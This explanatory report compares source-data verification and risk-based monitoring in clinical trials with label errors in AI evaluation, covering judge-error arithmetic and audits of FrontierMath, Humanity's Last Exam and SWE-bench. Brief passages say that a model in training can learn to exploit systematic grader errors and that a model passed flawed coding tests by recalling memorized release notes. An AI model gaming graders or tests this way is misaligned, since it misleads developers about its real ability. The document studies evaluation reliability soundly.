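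The other comparison, a French study called OPTIMON, was less favourable. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022), a thesis that contains the full Cochrane review, reports its results for 759 patients at 68 sites. Major problems remained for 40% of patients under the risk-based plan and 34% under full monitoring. The uncertainty around that gap extended past the limit the researchers had set, so OPTIMON did not show that risk-based monitoring was non-inferior.

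The two plans left different errors behind. Eligibility problems remained for 12% of patients under the lighter plan and 6% under full monitoring, perhaps because confirming that a patient belonged in the trial usually means reading the medical notes. Consent problems were less common under the lighter plan (7% compared with 10%), where staff had checked consent forms remotely, using a form designed for the purpose. This cheap check for one known problem seems to have worked better than a general inspection.

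Cochrane reviewers pooled ADAMON and OPTIMON and found that patients under risk-based monitoring were 1.03 times as likely to have a major problem, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. They are "moderately certain" that the risk-based approach is not inferior. That is a little too confident, because the interval allows for a third more patients with a major problem and one of the two studies failed its own non-inferiority test. A safer summary is that the studies showed no clear difference in major problems and that risk-based monitoring cost much less.

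Supporters of targeted checking also hope that the errors it leaves will be in less important data. *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* found some sign of this. Risk-based monitoring left slightly more errors overall, but the error rate in the main efficacy data was 0.15%, against 0.28% under traditional monitoring. In the main safety data, the rate was 0.49% under risk-based monitoring and 0.67% under traditional monitoring, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures come from only four trials, and the monitoring method was not randomly assigned within them, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap.

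### Where the saved work goes

The savings in ADAMON and OPTIMON include only the monitors' work and travel. Klatte notes that neither study counted any extra work at the coordinating centre, where staff have to deal with errors that monitors no longer catch.

Another French study, MONITORING, compared full SDV with a targeted version that covered only the key data, using the forms of 126 patients in six trials. Both versions then went through the same data-management checks for missing and inconsistent entries. With the fully verified database taken as correct, errors remained in 1.47% of all data and 0.78% of key data after targeted SDV.

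Targeted SDV cut the monitors' time from 317 hours to 140. It also produced 587 more queries, because data managers now found mistakes that a monitor would have corrected earlier. The researchers assumed that each query took half an hour of staff time, so the extra queries added 294 hours. The targeted approach saved €5,841 on monitoring but added €8,922 for queries, so it cost about €3,100 more overall.

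That result depends heavily on the half hour per query. By the same figures, targeted SDV would have saved time if staff had handled each query in less than about 18 minutes, which teams used to the method might manage. A developer who replaces human review of labels with automatic consistency checks would still need to budget for people to resolve what the checks flag.

### When visits make a site look worse

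Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020) tested site visits on a large scale in START, a trial that compared times for starting HIV treatment. As they report in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, they randomly assigned 99 sites to a yearly visit and 97 to none. All 196 sites had central monitoring, and their own staff carried out local checks twice a year. Violations were found for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others.

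Unlike ADAMON, START counted the violations that monitoring found. Visits can raise that count by uncovering violations that would otherwise stay hidden, but they can also lower it, because a site that expects a visit or has learned from the last one may commit fewer violations.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of participants at unvisited sites had a violation and that the central and local checks found 3.8%. Suppose also that visits prevented a fifth of violations and exposed most of the rest. The visited sites would then have a lower true rate than the unvisited sites (8% versus 10%) but a higher recorded rate (6.4% versus 3.8%). The recorded rate at visited sites could also be 6.4% if visits prevented nothing. Distinguishing these cases would have required an independent audit of both groups, as in ADAMON.

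Late reports show how this can happen. START counted certain serious events as violations if a site reported them more than six months after they occurred. Visited sites had 34 participants with late reports of severe adverse events or unplanned hospital stays, and the other sites had 19. Some of the visited sites probably reported an old event because a monitor had just found it. At an unvisited site, the same event might never have reached the database, in which case it would not have been counted as late.

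The largest relative difference was in eligibility violations, which were found for 12 participants at visited sites and one at unvisited sites. As in OPTIMON, eligibility seems hard to check remotely. However, according to Klatte, site staff were the first to notice 38% of these violations, so the monitors did not discover all of them.

The visits cost just over $2 million. At the unvisited sites' rate, about 55 fewer participants at the visited sites would have had a recorded violation, so the visits cost roughly $37,000 for each additional participant with one. Wyman Engen and colleagues considered the visits of limited value to the trial, since the extra violations mostly had minor consequences and neither group had any fraud.

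Cochrane's summary goes further and states that none of the findings missed without visits had a serious impact. Monitors never went to the unvisited sites, so this is an inference from what they found elsewhere. The inference is reasonable for common problems but much weaker for a rare disaster at a single site.

### Whether triggers find the worst sites

Risk-based monitoring saves money only if it sends monitors to the right sites. Stenning and colleagues tested whether it does in the TEMPER study of three large cancer trials. Whenever a trial team chose a site because of its triggers, a computer program proposed a comparison site with a similar number of patients and time in the trial, but a much lower trigger score. Monitors visited both sites, normally within four weeks of each other, and the researchers compared 42 pairs.

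Monitors found at least one new major or critical problem on 88% of the triggered visits and 81% of the untriggered ones. The seven-point gap could easily be due to chance, so by this measure the triggers hardly distinguished between sites.

Most of the problems concerned consent, and most of those involved re-consent, in which patients sign an updated form because, for example, new information about side effects has emerged. Many sites were slow to collect the new signatures, regardless of how well they performed otherwise. Before the first analysis, a committee that did not know which visits were triggered recommended a second comparison that excluded re-consent findings. In that comparison the figures were 86% and 60%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

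The second comparison is probably the better guide. The researchers designed TEMPER to detect a gap of 30 points, but so many ordinary sites had a problem (81%) that even perfect triggers couldn't have produced a gap larger than 19. Critical problems were rarer. They appeared on 36% of triggered visits and 19% of untriggered ones, which also suggests that the triggers had some value, although the numbers are small.

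Even on the favourable measure, 60% of the sites without strong warning signs had a major or critical problem, so an absence of triggers is weak evidence that a site is fine. Stenning and colleagues concluded that monitors still needed to visit such sites unless the triggers or the central checks improved.

Most individual triggers predicted little. Slow answers to queries, departures from the trial plan and the team's own "general concern" about a site were modestly useful, while two popular choices, high recruitment and late forms, had no clear value. The number of roles the research nurse had in the trial, which none of the triggers used, was a better predictor. Excluding re-consent problems, monitors found major or critical problems at 94% of sites where the nurse had four roles, but at only 48% of sites where the nurse had six. The researchers looked at many possible predictors, so this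 needs confirming, but an experienced nurse who handles most of the trial could plausibly prevent many mistakes.

TEMPER also gives a rough idea of what SDV finds on a visit. Among the findings serious enough to count as major on their own, about twice as many involved missing information as wrong information: the site had failed to report 25 serious or notable events and 12 trial outcomes, while 19 findings were mismatches between the form and the notes.

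A smaller study by Knott and colleagues, which Klatte describes, had a more encouraging result. Monitors found major or critical problems at 11 of the 12 sites flagged by central statistics, but at only 2 of the 9 that regional staff had chosen because they thought the sites might have problems. The comparison covers only 21 sites, so different findings at a few of them could change the result. Cochrane pooled the study with TEMPER and rated the combined evidence for triggered visits as low-certainty.

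Better triggers may well be possible. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* re-examined TEMPER's findings and, by Klatte's account, concluded that feasible central processes could in theory have detected or prevented 98% of them. But the analysts already knew what the monitors had found.

### How statistics exposed a fraudulent centre

*The role of biostatistics in the prevention, detection and treatment*, an article on fraud in medical research, explains that convincing data are hard to invent, especially when many related measurements must be consistent. It adds that in a trial with many centres, each centre can be compared with the rest. Someone who makes up blood pressures, for example, may get the average right but make them vary too little.

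This happened in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which tested aspirin and another drug in 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre enrolled 438 of them. According to *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021), most of those 438 were real people with the right disease who had never received the trial's drugs. A monitor who only confirmed that these patients existed would have found nothing wrong.

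Inconsistencies in the centre's forms made the trial team suspicious, and in June 1992 they began a detailed statistical assessment. Blood pressures and the number of capsules that patients returned varied too little, and there were very few adverse events. An audit followed in January 1993, and by June blood tests had confirmed the fraud. The centre had sent in samples mixed from the blood of a few individuals.

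Tudur Smith and colleagues cite the case as fraud that site visits had missed. De Viron and colleagues do not describe what earlier visits found, but they credit the discovery to the forms, the statistics and the laboratory. George and Buyse (2015), in *Data fraud in clinical trials*, claim more broadly that central statistics can reveal fraud that conventional visits miss.

de Viron and colleagues later tested whether software could have caught the centre sooner. Their analysts did not know which centre was fraudulent or what it had done. The software ran 838 statistical tests on each centre, comparing it with all the others, and combined the results into a single score:

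score = −log10(p)

Here p is roughly the probability that an ordinary centre would look at least this unusual by chance. A score above 1.3 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05 and flags the centre for attention. The fraudulent centre scored 4.14, a p-value of about 7 in 100,000.

Four other centres exceeded the threshold. One of them scored higher than the fraudulent centre because its patients were older and sicker than average. A high score shows that a centre is unusual, but a person still has to find out why.

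When the researchers reran the analysis on earlier data, the software first flagged the fraudulent centre at a point corresponding to May 1991, about a year before the trial team's own assessment. The centre's score was then only 1.73. About one in 60 honest centres would score that high by chance, so the flag would have justified a closer look but proved little. The data had also already been cleaned, and five of the seven authors worked for CluePoints, which sells this kind of software. Independent support is more general. For example, Hróbjartsson and colleagues write that central statistical monitoring has improved several indicators of data quality.

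Excluding the centre's data hardly changed the trial's result. The centre's patients had received none of the drugs, whichever group they were in, so their data could make a real difference between treatments look smaller but would not bias the result towards one treatment.

The method finds centres that differ from the others, so de Viron and colleagues warn that it may miss a fault affecting more than about 20% of the data, such as a misunderstanding of the trial plan that many centres share. Similarly, if most annotators follow the same mistaken guideline, the software may flag the one who labels correctly.

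## Which label errors cancel out and which change the result

In the British cancer trial, corrections to progression times largely cancelled out, but changes to tumour responses did not. Arithmetic on yes-or-no labels shows how both can happen.

### Equal error rates shrink a gap

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The grader wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers and wrongly accepts 10% of the wrong ones, so it passes 630 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The model scores 66% when it deserves 70%. For any yes-or-no label,

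observed rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Here p is the true rate of good outputs, a is the false acceptance rate (the share of bad outputs that the grader labels good) and b is the false rejection rate (the share of good outputs that it labels bad). Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The score is too high when p is below a/(a + b) and too low when p is above it. In the paper's example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates models that are right more often than that.

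Now let a second model, graded with the same 10% error rates, get 750 of the 1,000 questions right. It scores 70%, so a true gap of five points appears as four. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's gives the general rule:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

The better model still scores higher as long as a + b is below 1, which is true of any grader that does better than a coin flip, but both scores misstate the models' accuracy.

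The number of items needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so these errors multiply that number by 1/(1 − a − b)². If a and b are both 10%, the gap shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the sample has to be 1.56 times as large to keep the same power (the chance of detecting a real difference). That factor is accurate only when the true rates are near 50%. At 70% it is about 1.67, because the errors also make each score a little noisier, and for rare outcomes it can be much larger.

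One clinical trial used a language-processing program, very like an AI grader, to search medical notes for its outcome, which was whether doctors had discussed the goals of care with a patient. According to *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, the trial's 2,512 patients were enough to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points if the program made no mistakes. If it missed 20% of the discussions and wrongly reported one for 20% of the other patients, the detectable difference would be 9 points by the rule above. The researchers' fuller calculation also put it below 10.

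Most clinical data have far fewer errors than that, and when a and b add up to 1%, a trial needs only about 2% more patients. But *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* found that the worst quarter of published error rates ranged from 9% to 28% of data fields. It concluded that reported error rates could require samples at least 20% larger, which implies an a + b of about 9% under the formula. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest recruiting extra patients to allow for random errors, as trials already do for missing data.

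For ranking, labelling more items can help more than labelling each item more accurately. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compares ways of spending a fixed labelling budget to find the better of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes. Suppose each label is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of three independent labels is right 97.2% of the time, which raises the observed gap between the classifiers from 80% to 94% of the true gap, but the budget then covers only a third as many items. By the inverse-square rule, single labels on three times as many items give more than twice as much information about which classifier is better. The paper proves that single labels win when the budget is large enough, unless new items are expensive or the label errors favour the worse classifier. This result does not justify using noisy labels when the score itself matters.

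Clinical trials often report ratios, which errors affect a little differently. In *Quality in clinical trials* (2021), the Oxford epidemiologist Rory Collins argued that sponsors worry too much about data quality, and gave the example of a hypothetical trial with 10,000 patients in each group.

| | Events, treatment group | Events, control group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True events only | 800 | 1,000 | 0.78 |
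| 180 false events added to each group | 980 | 1,180 | 0.81 |
| 20% of real events missing from each group | 640 | 800 | 0.79 |

Only about 2% of the patients who had no event were wrongly recorded as having one, yet these 180 false events distort the ratio more than missing a fifth of the real events does. Missing events lower the count in each group by the same proportion, which leaves the ratio almost unchanged, while false events add the same number to each group and so pull the ratio towards 1.

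Collins also gave a real example, the Heart Protection Study, which tested a cholesterol drug against a placebo in about 20,500 patients. Adjudicators reduced the count of major vascular events from about 4,950 to 4,620, but the risk ratio only moved from 0.77 to 0.76. This is good evidence that the reporting errors affected both groups about equally, as one would hope when the control group takes a placebo.

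### Unequal error rates can reverse an order

Suppose two models are right 70% and 72% of the time, and the grader never rejects a right answer. It accepts 15% of the first model's wrong answers but only 5% of the second's, perhaps because the first model sounds more confident when it is wrong. The first model then scores 74.5% (70% plus 15% of the remaining 30%) and the second scores 73.4%, so the worse model ranks higher by about one point. A false acceptance rate of just over 11% for the first model would have put it ahead.

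Grading more answers doesn't correct the order, because the two scores settle closer to 74.5% and 73.4%. The wrong order has a roughly even chance of looking statistically significant with about 12,000 graded answers from each model, and is almost certain to with 50,000.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Fiedler compared two AI judges' verdicts with the answer key for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

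The judges were particularly bad at distinguishing Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J, defined as 1 − a − b, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. The two judges had a J of 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

A developer who knows a and b can correct a score by running the formula backwards:

corrected rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

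For the model that scored 66% above, this gives (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80, or 70%. Lee and colleagues estimate a and b from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Estimating these rates once and applying them to every model can't fix a wrong ranking, because subtracting the same number from two scores and dividing them by the same number leaves the higher score higher. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction widened two gaps that were in the wrong direction, from 12.7 and 11.5 points to 33.0 and 21.8.

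Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from correctly labelled answers by each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate. It put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. With a judge this poor, it is sensible to make a weaker claim or find a better judge.

*Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, which concerns studies of medical databases, treats equal error rates as an assumption that researchers should justify. For AI judges, Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but a weaker one in mathematics, where the J values did not clearly differ between the models. Yet the raw mathematics verdicts put Gemma about four points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Two models can have the same J with different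 mixtures of false acceptances and false rejections, so a developer should compare a and b as well.

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and passes any answer that matches its own. Two stronger models both get those 84 right. One also gets 4 of the remaining 16 right and the other gets 8, so their true scores are 88 and 92. The judge is wrong on those 16 questions, so it passes only wrong answers there and scores the models 96 and 92.

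Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if every model is right wherever such a judge is right, the judge reverses their whole ranking. Real models get some of those questions wrong. Llama 3 70B badly scrambled but did not fully reverse the ranking of ten leading models of mid-2024 when it judged them on a broad multiple-choice test, even though its own accuracy was 79%.

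Dorner and colleagues also calculate the worst case. If a judge assesses a share r of a model's answers correctly, its errors can move that model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, a developer can safely rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the developer would need agreement above 99% to guarantee a correct ranking. Few judges will reach this worst case, but a high agreement rate doesn't rule it out.

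Randomisation gives trials some protection because it makes the two groups of patients alike at the start, but it doesn't ensure that staff record both groups equally well afterwards. In the British cancer trial, the two databases disagreed about the number of serious adverse events for 33 control patients and 20 patients on the experimental treatment. The difference could be chance, but Tudur Smith and colleagues wondered whether doctors had been more vigilant about the new drug. A developer who rechecks only the new model's failures by hand would introduce a similar bias.

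Nobody can randomise a model's writing style. Hiding the models' names from the grader helps, but the grader can still see the style of the answers and may well respond to it.

### When the level is the result

Even random errors with equal rates can mislead when the score itself matters. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time loses credit for a correct answer on about 4.9% of the questions. It also makes real mistakes on 2%, so it scores about 93%, and around seven in ten of its recorded failures are due to errors in the key.

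If the next model halves the real mistakes, from 2% to 1%, the score rises only from about 93% to 94%. Recorded failures fall by about 14%, so a developer who looked only at the score would see slow progress. A perfect model would score 95%. A score well above that would suggest the model had learned the key's errors, perhaps because the test had leaked into its training data.

Label errors distort the result more when the event being measured is rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations with a model is harmful, and that a grader catches all of these but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. Here p is the rate of harmful outputs, and the false alarms (which count as false rejections) take the place of a in the formula. Among 100,000 conversations, the grader flags 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. About nine in ten flags are false, and the observed rate is 1.1%, eleven times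 the true rate. If the developer had set a limit of 0.5%, the model would fail even though its true rate is 0.1%.

Comparing two models on such a rare event also takes more conversations than the 1/(1 − a − b)² rule suggests. A second model with twice the true rate of harm, 0.2%, would show an observed rate of 1.2%. The gap between the two observed rates is still 99% of the true gap, but false alarms add so much noise to both rates that the comparison needs nearly eight times as many conversations as it would without them.

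Repeating the check can reduce false alarms. *Replicate Testing of Clinical Endpoints Can Prevent No-Go Decisions for Beneficial Vaccines* recommends repeating tests in vaccine trials and counting an infection only if most of them are positive. If three independent checks each have a 1% false alarm rate, the chance that at least two wrongly flag the same harmless conversation is about 0.03%. In the example, that would leave only about 30 false flags alongside the 100 true ones. But an AI judge that reads the same conversation three times will probably make the same mistake each time, so the second and third checks should come from people or a different kind of grader.

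Errors that affect both groups equally can also spoil a comparison that depends on a limit. *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes* (Grint, White and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials of a new tuberculosis vaccine for infants. Each trial tested whether infection was less than 1.25 times as common with the new vaccine as with the existing one. The true ratio was set at exactly 1.25, so only 2.5% of trials should have passed the vaccine.

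The true infection risk under the existing vaccine was 2%. When the test was wrong for 5% of infected and 5% of uninfected children, 96.8% of the trials passed the new vaccine. Most of the positive results were false, so infection looked about as common in both groups (6.8% and 7.3%). False positives caused nearly all of these passes, since only 2.2% of the trials passed the vaccine when the test missed 5% of infections but gave no false positives.

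A developer who wants to show that a new model gives harmful answers at most 1.25 times as often as the old one could make the same mistake. A limit on the difference between the two rates would be safer, because the test in these simulations would still show 90% of the true difference. The problem may also have affected ADAMON, the German comparison of monitoring plans, which set its limit on an odds ratio. If its auditors made mistakes equally often at both kinds of site, the two plans would have looked more alike than they were.

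### The conditions behind the clinical finding

Full checking of records rarely changed a trial's main conclusion, and the arithmetic suggests four conditions that made this likely.

The first is that errors were few. A larger sample can make up for purely random errors, so those don't have to be rare, but a low error rate limits the damage from errors that aren't random. If no more than 1% of the labels in each group are wrong, no pattern of errors can move the gap between the groups by more than two percentage points.

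The errors also had to be unrelated to the groups compared, as the typing errors in dates of death seem to have been. Third, the conclusion had to be a difference between groups averaged over many records. The survival result in the British cancer trial depended on nearly 500 deaths, whereas the tumour response result depended on fewer than 90 responders. Finally, nothing the trial measured adapted to the errors.

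| Condition | Ranking models | Deciding whether a model meets a limit | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are few | Only if they are few compared with the gap | Only if they are few compared with the limit | Depends on the task and the grader |
| Errors are unrelated to what is compared | Uncertain, needs checking for each model | Not enough, since equal errors still shift the level | Often not, if the grader favours a style |
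| The conclusion is a contrast averaged over many records | Yes | No | Partly |
| Nothing adapts to the errors | Yes, until developers use the scores to choose or adjust models | Yes, if the developer tests the model only once | No |

Ranking models is the use of labels that most resembles a clinical trial. If two models differ by ten points and the grader's error rates are similar for both, rechecking every label is unlikely to change which one scores higher. Rechecking could much more easily reverse a one-point lead, especially if the developer tried twenty versions of a model and kept the highest scorer, because that version will tend to be one whose style the grader favours.

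False alarms matter more to a decision about a limit when their rate is high relative to that limit. A 1% false alarm rate hardly matters if the limit is 30%, but it makes a 0.5% limit impossible to apply without checking the flags.

Training partly meets the third condition, because methods like R1-Zero's compare attempts at the same question, and random errors partly average out over millions of labels. It fails the fourth condition, because a model can learn to exploit systematic errors.

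## Errors in evaluation labels and what correcting them changed

Leaving labels unchecked is safest when errors are few, but several well-known AI benchmarks have many. Source data verification changed about 1% of the data in a typical clinical trial. Reviewers who rechecked benchmark questions, answer keys and grading programs have found faults in 1% to 42% of the items.

### How FrontierMath's error rate went from 5% to 42%

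FrontierMath is a mathematics test for AI models, with problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large whole number, and a script compares that answer with the key. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private, so few outsiders can look for mistakes.

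Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random subsample had then found errors in about 1 in 20. They considered this rate comparable with that of other major benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the estimate from the original release as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the question as well as faults in the key or the script. By then Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. It used 10% in its calculations as a safety margin, not because another audit had found that rate.

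In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released the new version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350. A third of 350 is about 117, so the later work seems to have found more errors as well as confirming ones already flagged.

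The first estimate was probably too low because the second reviewers passed faulty problems. Chance in a small sample can't plausibly explain it. The 2024 announcement doesn't give the size of the subsample, but suppose it was only 20 problems, one of them faulty. If 42% of all the problems had errors, a random 20 would include no more than one faulty problem about 3 times in 10,000. If the true rate was already 42%, an estimate of 5% means the reviewers caught about one error in eight, and an estimate of 7% means they caught one in six.

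Those fractions are rough because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. Still, they suggest that even well-qualified auditors had very low sensitivity. Checking a larger sample in the same way would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have been wrong.

The task was also harder in 2024, when no model solved more than 2% of the problems, so model answers gave reviewers almost no clue about where the key might be wrong. Publishing a problem didn't guarantee that anyone would catch its errors either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one of the ten public problems in a set dated February 2025 had an error in its statement, which Epoch AI fixed only in January 2026. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

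### What the correction did to scores and rankings

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical" and reported that scores rose for all models while their rankings stayed similar. This is roughly what one would expect if every model that attempts a faulty problem fails it.

The size of the rise is harder to determine. FrontierMath has a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller, harder Tier 4. Before the correction, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported Tiers 1–3 scores from 36.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with the standard GPT-5.5 at 51.7%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the standard GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4 after the correction. The two scores come from different problems and probably different test settings, but a model would not normally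 do so much better on the harder set.

Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 172 (57%) needed no correction. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 57%, and GPT-5.5 Pro was already close to it. That limit was probably not exact, because some faults may have been mild enough for a model to reach the expected answer anyway. But a reader who took 52% to mean that the best models failed half of these problems would have badly underestimated them.

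Part of the apparent progress since then also comes from the correction. The Decoder compares Claude Fable 5's 88% on the corrected Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 at the start of 2026. Only 31 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems were sound. If Fable 5 had solved 88% of those and none of the others, it would have scored about 55% on the old version, so most of the improvement is real.

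"Similar" rankings may still differ in order. In OpenAI's list, GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5.5 by 0.7 points, or about two problems, so corrections to 128 problems could easily have swapped them. In January 2026, Epoch AI made a smaller correction that raised only some models' scores. It found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem, worth about two points, and regraded the stored answers. Five models or settings gained credit, all of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

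A second problem was misstated, so Epoch AI had to rerun models on it. It reran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Weaker models were unlikely to solve it, so skipping them saved effort with little risk of missing a correct solution. But rerunning only the top models can raise only their scores, which might distort the comparison on an easier benchmark.

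### A conclusion that depended on the error rate

In an October 2025 post, Epoch AI estimated how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve. Together, 127 runs of various models solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. Extra attempts solved fewer and fewer new problems, and by extrapolating from this trend, Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited retries would solve less than 70%. It then set aside 10% of the problems as possibly erroneous, which left 20% that were probably too hard for the models.

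With an error rate of 43% in these tiers, the same subtraction gives a negative number. The share of problems that some model had solved in October 2025 (57%) is almost exactly the share that Epoch AI later left unchanged. It is quite possible that models had already solved nearly all the sound problems at least once, although the match may be partly a coincidence, since the two groups of problems need not be the same.

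Epoch AI had tried to check its estimate by drawing ten unsolved problems at random and giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none. Wrong answer keys would produce the same result however many attempts the model had, though at the time it looked like evidence of a limit on the model. The post's title was right about the benchmark as it stood, but perhaps because of errors in the keys rather than the model's limits.

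### Humanity's Last Exam and the search for hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge across many subjects. More than 1,000 specialists contributed to it, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed errors. It concluded that about 30% of the answers in those subjects were likely wrong. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, ran its own checks in response, found an error rate of 18%, and revised the exam's paper.

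A model that knew every right answer would score about 70% if 30% of the key is wrong and about 82% if 18% is wrong, unless it happened to share some of the key's mistakes. The two figures can reasonably differ because checking these questions often means deciding which publication to trust, or whether an odd exception counts. One disputed question asked what snakeflies have been recorded eating and offered New Zealand species among the options, although snakeflies never became established there.

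The way the organisers selected questions probably raised the error rate. They wanted questions that leading models could not answer, so they tried each one on several models and rejected it if the models got it right. A question with a wrong answer key usually passes this filter, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys, and the models can answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. If all 50 faulty ones survive, the filter alone has raised the error rate from 5% to 21%. The same thing happens more slowly to any benchmark as models improve, because faulty questions make up a growing share of those the models still fail.

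### Coding tests that reject good code

Coding benchmarks usually use tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model reads the description of a real problem in an open-source program and writes a fix. The model passes if its fix passes a set of tests, which it doesn't see, based on the fix the program's developers made.

OpenAI cleaned this benchmark in 2024 by having three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

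That percentage applies only to tasks chosen because a model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. A targeted audit like this is a good way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked work that the description didn't mention. In one of them, the developers of a mathematics program had repaired three faults at once and the tests checked all three, but the model received a description of only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but still failed the task.

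If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the tests would explain much of the slowdown. But some models did pass such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that the model had seen material about some of the tasks in training. In one case, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered this setting from the program's release notes.

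An overly strict test can therefore reward memorization. This error is differential because it favors whichever model has seen more of the source material. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about that much in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the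 engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 passes. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56.

Some of these passes occurred because the tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%, the largest difference between the two groups. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score, and neither OpenAI audit includes rescored results that would show which.

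OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. However, its examples come from public code, so anyone can check them.

### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and faulty graders

These audits use the word "error" for different faults, which need different repairs.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The answer listed as correct is false | Change the key and regrade the stored answers |
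| Ambiguous or incomplete question | The description covers one of three faults that the tests check | Rewrite or remove the question, then run the models again |
| Faulty grader | A right answer fails because of how the model wrote it | Fix the grader and regrade the stored answers |

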